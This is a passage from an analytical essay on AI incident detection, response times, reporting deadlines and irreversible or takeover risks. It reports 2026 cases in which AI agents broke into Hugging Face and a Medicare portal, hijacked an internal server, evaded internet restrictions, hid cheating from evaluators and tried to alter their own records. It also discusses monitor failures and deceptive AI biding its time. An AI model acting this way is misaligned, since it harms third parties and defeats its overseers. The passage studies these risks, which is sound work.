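Better AI can raise all three, but by very different amounts. Suppose an attack requires ten steps in a row and the AI can't retry a step that fails. If it succeeds at each step half the time, about one attack in 1,000 works. If it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, about one in nine works, making success about 110 times as likely. Improving from 90 to 99 per cent at each step raises the attack's chance of success from 35 to 90 per cent, less than tripling it. Harm can therefore stay close to zero through years of steady progress, rise steeply within months and then level off, even if nobody changes their defences.

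Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it, although they admit that nobody has a common unit for measuring both. If control improves as fast as ability, the gap stays the same, but it can still be unsafe if it was too large to begin with. A widening gap may still leave the existing safeguards with a margin to spare. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that, besides intelligence, the danger from an AI acting on its own depends on its freedom to act, its access to tools and money, its ability to keep running and the weakness of the safeguards around it. A highly intelligent but isolated system that can only answer questions may be less dangerous than a mediocre one that controls a power grid.

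A failure that spreads by itself has its own doubling time, which depends on computers, people or factories. In the earlier example of an escaped AI, the number of copies doubled every ten days because each copy took ten days to earn the money for another. Making the AI smarter would shorten the doubling time only if it could then earn or steal faster.

The doubling time for capability matters most for preparation. If the time horizon doubles every four months and a law takes two years to pass and come into force, the law will apply to systems with horizons 64 times as long as those its drafters knew. Harm need not grow by the same factor. Measuring its growth requires counts of attempts, successes and damage, which are much harder to obtain than test scores.

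## How quickly have AI incidents been noticed and answered?

In the best-documented AI incidents so far, people took between a few days and more than half a year to notice what an AI system had done. Most involved agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, and most happened while an AI company was testing or training them. None grew into a disaster, so they are poor evidence of how fast AI failures escalate, but better evidence of how long people take to notice and respond to them.

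The table lists eight incidents that became public between November 2025 and September 2026. "By" marks the latest possible date for a step whose exact date is unknown.

| Incident | Onset | First noticed | Containment | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies use Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations | Unknown | Mid-September 2025, by Anthropic | Over the next ten days | Over the next ten days | 13 November 2025 |
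| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026, by OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | 16 September 2026 |
| OpenAI agents put a workbook on the public internet | April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 16 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | By 30 July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July 2026 |
| Incident at Google | May 2026 | By September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | September 2026 |
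| OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 August, by OpenAI | 15 September | 10 September | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | By 16 July at Hugging Face; from 20 July at OpenAI | Hugging Face noticed by itself | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July |
| OpenAI agent gets round internet restrictions in training | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September | By 25 September | Unknown | By 25 September |

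The October upload has the longest known detection time. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the upload to October, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered what seems to be the same upload on 25 May. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to notice the upload and almost four more to tell the public. The upload did little harm, which may be why nobody noticed it sooner.

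### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on Thursday 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates the discovery only to "earlier this week", which means two to five days after the break-in began on 11 July. The intruder had spread through several internal systems over the weekend. The company then changed its alarms so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

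Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring detected the attack. Its staff then used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. The commercial models they tried first blocked their requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they completed the analysis with an open-weight model on their own computers. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an emergency, in case their usual one blocks their requests.

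OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alarm flagged odd activity inside OpenAI, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had collected. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on the day they compared their evidence.

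By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them. Nobody at OpenAI had stopped the attack. Hugging Face later reconstructed it and dated the last recorded action to the afternoon of 13 July, a week before OpenAI recognised its part.

OpenAI took nine days to recognise what its agents had done, counting from 11 July. But its technical report on the incident describes signs of trouble that staff had seen earlier. Around 26 May, one team saw an agent using an internal software server to exchange messages with other agents, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the same server as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July,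 after the server had failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, but there was more than one kind of failure. In May, somebody saw the behaviour, but even in early July the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, so the detection time was still running, as it was for the operators at Three Mile Island. On 27 June, people who could have stopped the test knew which test it was and decided to let it continue, and a better alarm wouldn't have changed that decision. OpenAI lost 55 days if detection should have ended on 26 May, or 23 days if it should have ended on 27 June.

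Staff responded quickly on 5 July. They took the server offline that day, had further protections in place by the next, and restarted the tests on 7 July. On 8 July, about three days after the shutdown, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. OpenAI had fixed the first weakness but was still running agents that would look for another, including some from a model that had been in training while the first message board existed.

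OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its public products would have caught the attack. When it ran its automatic review system on records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but the staff already knew that those records contained an attack. Judging whether the system would have shortened the detection time also requires knowing how many false alarms it raises on a normal day, because people who receive hundreds may dismiss a real one.

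Most of what the public knows about the missed signals comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked two outside research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period begins after all three earlier signals and ends before OpenAI recognised the attack.

### The Australian Medicare portal

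In June 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent couldn't get all the data it wanted, so it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It read internal files and left a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. With these messages, we can split the total lag into its parts.

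| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI recorded it | 54 days |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 29 days |
| Until the agency's staff read the email | 1½ days |
| Until they took the portal offline | 4 days |

The email therefore arrived 83 days after the break-in. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the more common figure of 84 days, which counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

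OpenAI found the break-in only because it was searching the records of billions of past test and training runs for misbehaviour. It attributed the next 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking was reasonable, since wrongly accusing its own software would have wasted other people's time too, but Services Australia didn't need a full account to act. Once its staff read the email, they confirmed the weakness in four days, including a weekend.

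The agency had its own delays. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for reporting security problems, which staff checked once a day. They rated the incident's impact "low". The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up earlier that year, heard about it nine days after the email arrived. That afternoon, a minister's aide had asked whether anybody had told the institute, adding that "we will get asked when they were advised".

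Services Australia never noticed the intruder by itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government will investigate why. Taking the portal offline closed a weakness that had been open to anyone else for at least 88 days, but it was too late to interrupt the break-in because the agent had apparently finished long before anyone was looking for it. If a criminal had found the same weakness in July, hearing about OpenAI's discovery in August would have helped the agency a great deal, and a month spent checking the facts would have been a harmful delay.

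### Who noticed first, and what took longest?

Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI did, but in the Medicare case OpenAI noticed and the victim didn't. The difference probably has something to do with how noticeable the agents' activity was. The attack on Hugging Face consisted of many thousands of actions over several days against a company with its own security team, while the Medicare agent read some files and left.

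The developer, Anthropic, noticed the espionage campaign first for a different reason. Its customers send their requests through its computers, and it watches for misuse. It spotted the spies in mid-September 2025, closed their accounts over about ten days and warned the affected organisations. OpenAI also monitors its public products, but until the summer of 2026 it monitored its own experiments, including these tests, less closely. It had switched off some safeguards in the tests to measure what the models could do.

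Where the dates are known, noticing the incident usually took longer than anything that followed. It took 54 of the 88 days in the Medicare case and about seven of the eleven months between the October upload and its disclosure. The Hugging Face case also fits the pattern if one counts from the first signals in May. The espionage campaign can't be compared because its start date is unknown, but Anthropic reported it publicly two months after discovering it.

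Telling the victim does more to stop an incident than telling the public, but public disclosure can alert other companies that may be making the same mistake without knowing it. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents at once. One dated from October 2025, and OpenAI had known about at least three of the others for 38 to 114 days. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months late.

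OpenAI has since set itself targets for publishing incidents. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, the company will publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, particularly those that involve other organisations, can take longer. This exception is reasonable, because publishing a weakness before its owner has fixed it helps attackers, but it also means that the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins would probably have been exempt from both deadlines.

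### The incidents nobody has found

The record of AI incidents, like the databases of computer break-ins, omits incidents that nobody has noticed yet, so the average detection time looks shorter than it is.

Suppose that 100 incidents begin on the same day, and that people notice half of them after ten days and half after 300. Someone who lists the known incidents after 100 days will find 50, with an average detection time of ten days, but the average for all 100 is 155 days. Once people notice the other 50, detection will seem to have become much slower, although nothing has changed.

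The bias is stronger when incidents are becoming more common, because a larger share of them is recent and only the quickly noticed ones have had time to surface. If the number of new incidents doubles every T months, the chance that an incident with detection time D is already in the record is proportional to:

2^(−D/T)

Suppose that incidents double every four months, and that people notice half of them after one month and the other half after nine. The slow ones then make up 20 per cent of the recorded incidents, and the average recorded detection time is 2.6 months, although the true average is five. Epidemiologists face the same problem early in an outbreak, when infected people with long incubation periods haven't fallen ill yet. They can correct for it if they know how fast cases are growing. Nobody knows how fast the number of AI incidents is growing, because the count depends heavily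 on who is searching.

A late search can also make recorded detection times longer. When OpenAI went through its old runs in the summer of 2026, it found a batch of incidents that were already weeks or months old. Their detection times were long because the search began late. If OpenAI now checks every run as it happens, its detection times will fall sharply. This will be a real improvement, but the first few months of data will exaggerate it because they will leave out any incidents the new checks miss.

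Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc" and warned that the six new reports shouldn't be taken as a sign of how often its models misbehave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Fried and Sabin (2026) noted in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company has started a process for employees to report problems internally. A company that publishes many incidents may be looking harder than its rivals. The record also over-represents victims who can notice an attack and are willing to announce it. A small firm without a security team might never have found the agents that Hugging Face found within days.

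### Would a reporting deadline have helped?

Legislators have begun to set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stricter rule for the United States, requiring developers to tell a government agency within 24 hours.

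All four clocks start when the developer discovers the incident or establishes that one has occurred. The last two columns below show how each deadline would have applied to the Medicare case if the rule had covered it and the clock had started on 12 August, the Australian date by which OpenAI had recorded the break-in.

| Rule | Time allowed | Latest date for a report | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
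| Ortega's proposal | 24 hours | 13 August | 28 |
| New York | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | 24 |
| California | 15 days (24 hours if people are in imminent danger) | 27 August | 14 |

Even the strictest rule would have left a total lag of about 60 days, most of it before OpenAI noticed anything. The choice between 24 and 72 hours changes the lag by two days.

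These rules probably wouldn't have applied. California's mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare agent injured nobody. The Hugging Face incident is a better candidate because some of the models tried to hide their cheating from the test's evaluator, but it's debatable whether that raised the risk enough. Ortega's proposal covers systems released to the public, and both break-ins happened in internal tests. Ortega notes that it could in principle extend to systems a company uses internally.

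The reports would also have gone to the wrong place, because these rules require developers to tell a regulator. A California office that learned about the Medicare portal in August would still have had to tell the Australian government. Ortega's scheme would partly solve this, because the agency would coordinate containment as well as collect reports. He also wants named contacts on both sides and phone lines that are answered day and night, like those of the US nuclear regulator. OpenAI's email went unread for a day and a half, a delay that a phone call to the right person would have avoided.

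In the Hugging Face case, a reporting deadline that started on 20 July would have changed nothing, because OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. A duty to report near misses might have helped. US nuclear plants have such a duty. Ortega gives the example of a Connecticut plant that reported in 2024 that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown was imminent. US laboratories have 24 hours to report an organism that escapes containment, even if it comes nowhere near making anyone ill.

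Ortega would define an AI incident similarly. Before releasing a system, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable danger. The developer would then have to report any event that weakens a claim in that case. If OpenAI had made such a case for its tests and claimed that agents couldn't reach the internet without permission, the observation of 26 May would have contradicted the claim, and an outside agency would have heard about it more than six weeks before the attack. Staff on call would only have had to compare what they saw with what the company had written, rather than guess whether a disaster might follow.

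Ortega acknowledges that this definition lets a company reduce its duty to report by claiming as little as possible, and he suggests that the government review the cases before release. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery creates another problem, because a company doesn't have to report incidents it never finds. OpenAI's search of its old records exposed it to an Australian investigation that will consider whether the agent's actions broke the law. Ortega leaves open how actively developers should have to search. In the best-documented incidents, noticing took longer than reporting, so a duty to search could save more time than a shorter deadline.

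### What if the harm had been growing?

In the Medicare case, an 88-day delay did little visible damage because the agent had finished its task and stopped. The incident has a total lag but no escalation time to compare it with.

In the earlier example of a growing harm, the copies of an escaped AI doubled every ten days. At that rate, one copy would have become about 42 by the time OpenAI noticed the Medicare break-in, and about 460 by the time the portal went offline. OpenAI's nine days in the Hugging Face case would have allowed less than one doubling. With a doubling time of one day, one copy would have become 512 in those nine days.

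These figures are probably too pessimistic in one respect, because a growing harm becomes easier to notice. 400 copies of an AI stealing money to pay for computers would attract more attention than one agent reading a few files. People also act faster when they are frightened. Services Australia's staff took four days over an incident they had rated "low", whereas OpenAI's responders shut down the agents' access and removed 22 administrator accounts in the first hours of 20 July. If the agent had been deleting patients' records, somebody might have sent the email before the facts were fully validated.

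In another respect the figures may be too optimistic. OpenAI could reconstruct what happened because the models wrote out their reasoning in plain words, including their plans to deceive the evaluator. Some of the models also tried to erase or alter their own records, but these attempts were easy to recognise. A system that hid its actions competently would take longer to find, or would never be recorded as an incident.

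Containment was also unusually easy, because the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers and the company could switch them off. Finding them all still took some time. On 19 July, agents from a different model picked up keys that the earlier ones had left behind and regained control of the software server. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. They then found another version still running, which they shut down on 29 July. It was doing little and did no harm, but if it had been able to copy itself, they would have had to start containment again.

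## What if a harm comes all at once, or can happen only once?

When OpenAI's staff overlooked one running version of the model behind the Hugging Face attack, they still had time to find it and shut it down. Some harms happen too quickly for people to respond, and others leave them unable to try again after a failure. These are different problems, though people often treat them as the same.

A discrete harm does most of its damage at once, with no growth phase in which to respond. A single-shot catastrophe leaves no chance to recover and do better next time. A harm can have either property without the other.

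| | People can recover and do better next time | No second try |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | A gas explosion destroys a building | An asteroid that nobody has noticed wipes out humanity |
| Growing over time | A worm spreads through the Internet | People slowly lose the power to overrule AI systems |

A worm such as Slammer belongs in the lower row even though it spread faster than people could respond, because fast enough software could have limited its spread, whereas no response is fast enough once gas has ignited. The slow loss of power to AI is easy to misjudge because people may assume that a process lasting years leaves time to correct mistakes. They would have many chances to respond, but they might not notice when the last one had passed.

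Whether a harm is single-shot also depends on who suffers it. The people who die in an explosion get no second chance, but their city can change its building rules. If ransomware bankrupts a company, its competitors can still learn from the attack. A harm is single-shot for humanity only if nobody can use the lesson afterward.

### Learning between events

In March 1937, odorless natural gas collected under a school in New London, Texas, and exploded, killing nearly 300 pupils and teachers. Nobody could have responded between the spark and the collapse. But Texas soon required gas companies to add a strong smell to their gas, so people would notice a leak before the gas exploded.

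Defenders can likewise fail to stop each worm in time and still improve between worms, when they don't have to react within seconds. They were too slow for Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003. In October 2003, Microsoft began publishing patches on a fixed monthly schedule, and in 2004 it turned on the Windows firewall by default, which protected many computers from similar worms.

People can learn like this only if enough of them survive, they can find out what caused the harm, and the next event is similar enough for the lesson to apply.

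Even a modest chance that an event kills everyone becomes a large risk when such events repeat. If each event has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, a society that needs five events to learn a lesson has only a 59 per cent chance of surviving all five. People also learn with less harm when an event hits only some of them and the rest can watch. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give the Windows worms of the 2000s as a classic example of what can go wrong when everyone depends on the same software.

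The Apollo 1 fire is an example of a harm whose cause people could find. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes how the fire killed all three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in January 1967. The engineers understood every component and traced the fire to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They also found that the crew couldn't open the hatch without first releasing the cabin pressure, and that the controls for doing so were behind the fire. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded.

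Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies can't learn from failures in this way. When a model flatters users or cheats at a task, its developer usually retrains it until it does so less often, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. Their criticism is mostly fair, though investigators have more evidence than it suggests. OpenAI reconstructed much of the Hugging Face attack from the agents' written reasoning. But the reconstruction doesn't explain why training produced agents that would plan such an attack.

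Sometimes people can't agree on whether a product caused a harm, and then a society may learn very little from years of experience with it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where investigators can usually connect an accident to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute the product's role in the harms people blame on it.

The computer worms of 2017 show how a lesson from one attack can fail to protect against the next. In May, WannaCry spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. NotPetya used the same flaw 46 days later, but could also spread with passwords stolen from infected machines. Even if a company had patched nearly all its computers after WannaCry, NotPetya could still enter through an unpatched one and use stolen passwords to reach the rest.

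Many companies hadn't installed the patch by then. The comparison of times also applies between events, because people have to learn the lesson and act on it before the next event happens.

### What is it worth to wait?

If people can't undo a mistake, they may have a reason to wait even when a risk looks worth taking. The economists Arrow and Fisher showed this for the development of wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

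Suppose a government can drain a wetland and build on it. Building now is worth $110 million, and building in ten years is worth $100 million. The wetland itself is equally likely to be worth nothing or $200 million, perhaps because it protects a town from floods. Preserving it forever is therefore worth $100 million on average, so building now looks better.

But suppose scientists will know the wetland's value within ten years. If the government waits for their answer, half the time it will keep a wetland worth $200 million, and half the time it will build and gain $100 million, for an average of $150 million. Waiting beats building now by $40 million, even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks.

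Preservation is worth $50 million more once the government accounts for the chance to learn. Economists call this extra amount quasi-option value. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, this value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the government could restore the wetland cheaply, it could build now and correct the mistake later. If scientists would never know more than they do today, waiting would lose $10 million and gain nothing.

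The argument is weaker when people have to take the risk to learn about it. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anybody developed the land. If scientists could learn what the wetland does only by draining part of it, the government might do best to drain a small part. This is close to Wildavsky's case for trial and error. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while regulators study a new drug that might have helped.

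Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, but each year without one is evidence that it won't. If a disaster comes, some sectors can't give the technology up, and they do damage in proportion to how powerful it has become.

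Their numerical example assumes a 20 per cent chance that the technology will cause a disaster. If so, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology are then stuck with it. Each stuck sector does damage worth between one and five times its output. Output grows by 2 per cent a year with the old technology and 2.6 per cent with the new one, and the discount rate is 4 per cent a year.

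After 20 quiet years, the chance of a disaster still to come has fallen to 8.4 per cent. By then, the new technology produces nearly $113 for every $100 from the old one. Their formula gives these results for two sectors at that point:

| | Yearly gain from adopting, per $100 of old output | Expected yearly loss from a possible disaster | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least dangerous sector | $13 | $10.50 | Adopt |
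| Most dangerous sector | $13 | $78 | Wait |

The least dangerous sectors should adopt the technology after about 18 years, and the most dangerous after about 40. If the new technology makes output grow by 3.8 per cent a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower in that case partly because the better technology would also do more damage after a disaster. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay sacrifices a smaller share of them. Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology sooner because they bear only part of the damage.

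These dates depend on numbers that Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge are hugely uncertain. Their example also concerns a disaster that society survives. Another problem is that they assume the disaster is equally likely to arrive in any year, however widely people use the technology. If a danger appears only once AI passes some level of ability, twenty years without a disaster from weaker AI are little evidence that the danger doesn't exist.

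### Is detection useless against irreversible harm?

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) go further in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, claiming that only prevention works against an irreversible harm. They are US Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, and they describe the work as preliminary.

They use the familiar test for harms that people can reverse. In one example, a trading agent starts taking on too much debt and will reach its limit in 20 seconds. Software that checks it ten times a second needs about 3.5 seconds to be confident that something is wrong and a twentieth of a second to react, so it stops the agent in time. If the software checks only every 30 seconds, their formula gives a detection time of more than 17 minutes.

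For an irreversible act, such as wiping a company's only copy of a database, they give the probability that it happens within a time T as:

1 − e^(−ΛT)

Here Λ (lambda) is the average rate of such acts. If the rate is one per hundred years, the probability of at least one such act over ten years is 9.5 per cent, no matter how many monitors the company installs or how fast they work. The company can lower that probability only by taking away the agent's ability to do the damage, which lowers Λ.

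The formula gives this result because Nagaraj and Lee assume that the act takes no time and that nothing the monitors or their operators do can change its rate. Suppose a monitor detects at noon that an agent is collecting passwords it doesn't need, and an engineer switches the agent off at one o'clock. The agent then can't wipe the database at two. In the model, though, switching it off leaves the probability of the act unchanged.

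They defend the assumption by saying that the operator learns of the act only when it happens. That is true when no visible signs precede the act, but many acts have them. OpenAI's agents, for example, had been misusing an internal server for weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

Their argument also depends partly on how they define prevention. They accept that people might stop an irreversible act if it took time to complete, as when a bank holds every payment for a day before sending it, but they count such a delay as prevention. The delay helps only if somebody spots the fraudulent payments and cancels them that day, so the protection comes partly from detection.

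Another of Nagaraj and Lee's results depends on how reliable review can be. They simulate an agent that causes a catastrophe in at most 0.59 per cent of its sessions. The average loss in the worst 1 per cent of sessions is about $148,000, above the company's limit of $2,500, and they again assume that no amount of review reduces it. If reviewers could block 99 per cent of the catastrophes, the average would fall to about $1,500, which is within the limit, but whether they can has to be settled separately for each system. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their result weakens if review can block the act, and that their numbers are illustrative.

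Their practical advice is still sound. When an act is a single step that nobody can undo, the control has to come before the step. Trading firms, for example, have software that rejects any order above a set size, because catching an oversized trade afterwards would be too late. But the software has to detect that an order is too large before it can reject it, so even their best example of prevention relies on detection.

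### Looking for what comes before

The smell in natural gas works the same way. The explosion is still sudden, but the leak before it may last for hours. People can often detect a discrete harm in time if they look for something that has to happen first.

A nuclear explosion happens all at once, but a government needs time to build the bomb. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear material to find out whether countries are diverting it to weapons. It sets its timeliness goals for detecting a diversion largely by conversion time, the time a country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. Low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months to convert, and the goal is one year. Plutonium in spent fuel would take one to three months, and the goal is three months. Plutonium metal would take only seven to ten days, but the goal is one month.

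These goals leave very little time for a response. If inspectors take three months to discover that a country has diverted spent fuel, they have met their goal, but the country may already have made the parts. If it diverted plutonium metal, it may have made them three weeks before the inspectors find out, though it would still have to assemble the bomb. The goals make more sense as a deterrent, since a country that expects to be caught may decide not to try. To give other governments time to act, inspectors would have to find the diversion well before the conversion time was up.

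An asteroid impact is also sudden, but astronomers can calculate an orbit years ahead. The amount of warning depends on the orbit and on when telescopes happen to find the asteroid. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements ruled the impact out. Seven years might have been enough to deflect it, or at least to evacuate a city. But astronomers discovered it in December 2024, two days after it passed close to the Earth. If it had been on course to hit that month, nobody would have had any warning.

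Watching for earlier signs works only if people watch the right ones. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of monitors that count a coding agent's destructive operations but don't record what it destroys. If the agent switches from deleting scratch files to deleting the main copy at the same rate, their counts won't change, and adding more of these monitors won't help. A company using the agent needs a monitor that checks which files it deletes.

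Some threats, unlike asteroids, try to avoid detection. A government with a secret weapons programme tries to hide it from inspectors, and an AI that wanted to take over might try to hide its intentions from its developers.

### The argument that there is only one try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that people can't deal with threats to humanity's existence by trial and error, because there would be no opportunity to learn from the error. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he added that an AI with harmful goals might cooperate while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong enough to win. Yudkowsky and Soares argue along similar lines about any superintelligence built with methods like today's. Their combined argument runs roughly as follows:

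1. If a superintelligent AI wanted to take power from people, it would succeed, because it could outthink every attempt to stop it.
2. Developers can't reliably give an AI the goals they intend, so a superintelligent AI may well want to take power.
3. While an AI is too weak to win, it will either have no such plan or have a good reason to hide it.
4. Tests on weaker AI therefore leave out the situation that matters most, in which the AI really could take over.
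5. If it takes over, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

Developers would therefore have to succeed the first time they built an AI that could take over. This is true even if AI's abilities grow steadily over ten years, because there will still be a first occasion on which it could do so. Developers can learn from thousands of mistakes with weaker AI and still have no way to correct one that lets an AI take over.

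In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a dangerous AI would fail long before it had much power, because organisations hand over important decisions only to systems that have done well at less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

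This is a good answer to the fear that an AI will take its instructions too literally, but a weaker one to the fear that it will understand what people want and behave only until it no longer has to. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem. Developers have advantages over a deceptive model because they can examine its internal workings and use other AI systems to help catch it.

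They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this, as it did for the asteroid 2024 YR4. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because astronomers could measure the asteroid's path from a safe distance. If an AI behaves well whenever it can't win, settling the matter would require observing it in a situation where it could win, which would be too dangerous.

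Developers can try to get round this by staging a false opportunity. For example, they could leave an AI what looks like an unguarded route out of its computer and see whether it takes it. A very capable AI might recognise the trap, but a weaker one might not, and developers could use the weaker one to learn which training methods produce treachery. Crash tests tell car makers a great deal about real crashes because a car doesn't behave differently when it is being tested. An AI might, so how useful these tests are depends on whether it is working against the people who run them. If developers could establish that it wasn't, the moment when it became able to take over would be much less frightening.

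The chance of success also depends on how many safeguards have to hold. Suppose developers have six, and each has an independent one-in-three chance of failing against a superintelligence. The developers have a 9 per cent chance of success if all six have to work, and a 99.9 per cent chance if any one of them is enough. Real safeguards would fall somewhere in between. They would also be less independent, because an AI searching for a way out would look for a weakness they shared.

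### Would weaker systems give a warning?

A warning shot is a smaller, survivable event that reveals a larger danger in time to act. If weaker AI systems tried to seize power and failed, people would find out about the danger while they could still stop building stronger ones. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might make such an attempt even if it knew it would probably lose.

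Yudkowsky and Soares accept that warnings may come, but they advise against relying on them. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write on If Anyone Builds It. A clear disaster would almost certainly come from a much less capable AI, and people could draw the wrong conclusion. In their example, a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the danger was the wrong people having AI, and that the companies should hurry to build a better one to defend against pandemics. It might also be impossible to prove that AI had helped. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, and nothing in a virus would show that AI was involved.

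People also get used to warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010, some people thought the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, though only some of the time and in contrived situations. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as a collective shrug.

They wrote that in August 2025. After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI began to monitor its own experiments more closely, and the Australian government opened an investigation. These were real responses, but they mostly concerned agents breaking into computers. People could fix that problem completely and still not know how to control a superintelligence.

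*If Anyone Builds It* uses COVID-19 as its main example of a warning that people ignored. Before the pandemic, some experts worried about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. The book argues that even a remote chance that such work had killed millions should have been enough for governments to ban the riskiest experiments. Yet the research continued largely unhindered around the world, although by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. This is good evidence that a disaster can fail to produce a policy, but weaker evidence that people would ignore a disaster whose cause they knew. After the New London explosion, nobody doubted what had happened, and the remedy was cheap.

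For a warning shot to help, it has to happen early enough, people have to trace it to AI, governments have to act, and their action has to work against stronger systems too. If each of these has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, a warning shot helps only 24 per cent of the time. With five independent warning shots, the chance that at least one helps would be 75 per cent. But later warnings would add little if they all came from systems too weak to reveal the real danger, or if the same companies talked governments out of acting each time, because the chances would no longer be independent.

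A shock can also lead to a drastic policy that has little to do with its cause. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the United States later overthrew the government of Iraq. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some American officials had already wanted to do this and used the attacks as their opportunity. They think a minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in several governments already wanted the ban and had prepared for it.

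## What can lengthen the time available or shorten the response?

People can gain time against a growing harm by noticing it sooner, responding faster, slowing its growth, or moving the point of no return further away. The best evidence on the first two comes from public health, where many countries now record when an outbreak began, when somebody noticed it and when officials responded.

### The 7-1-7 target

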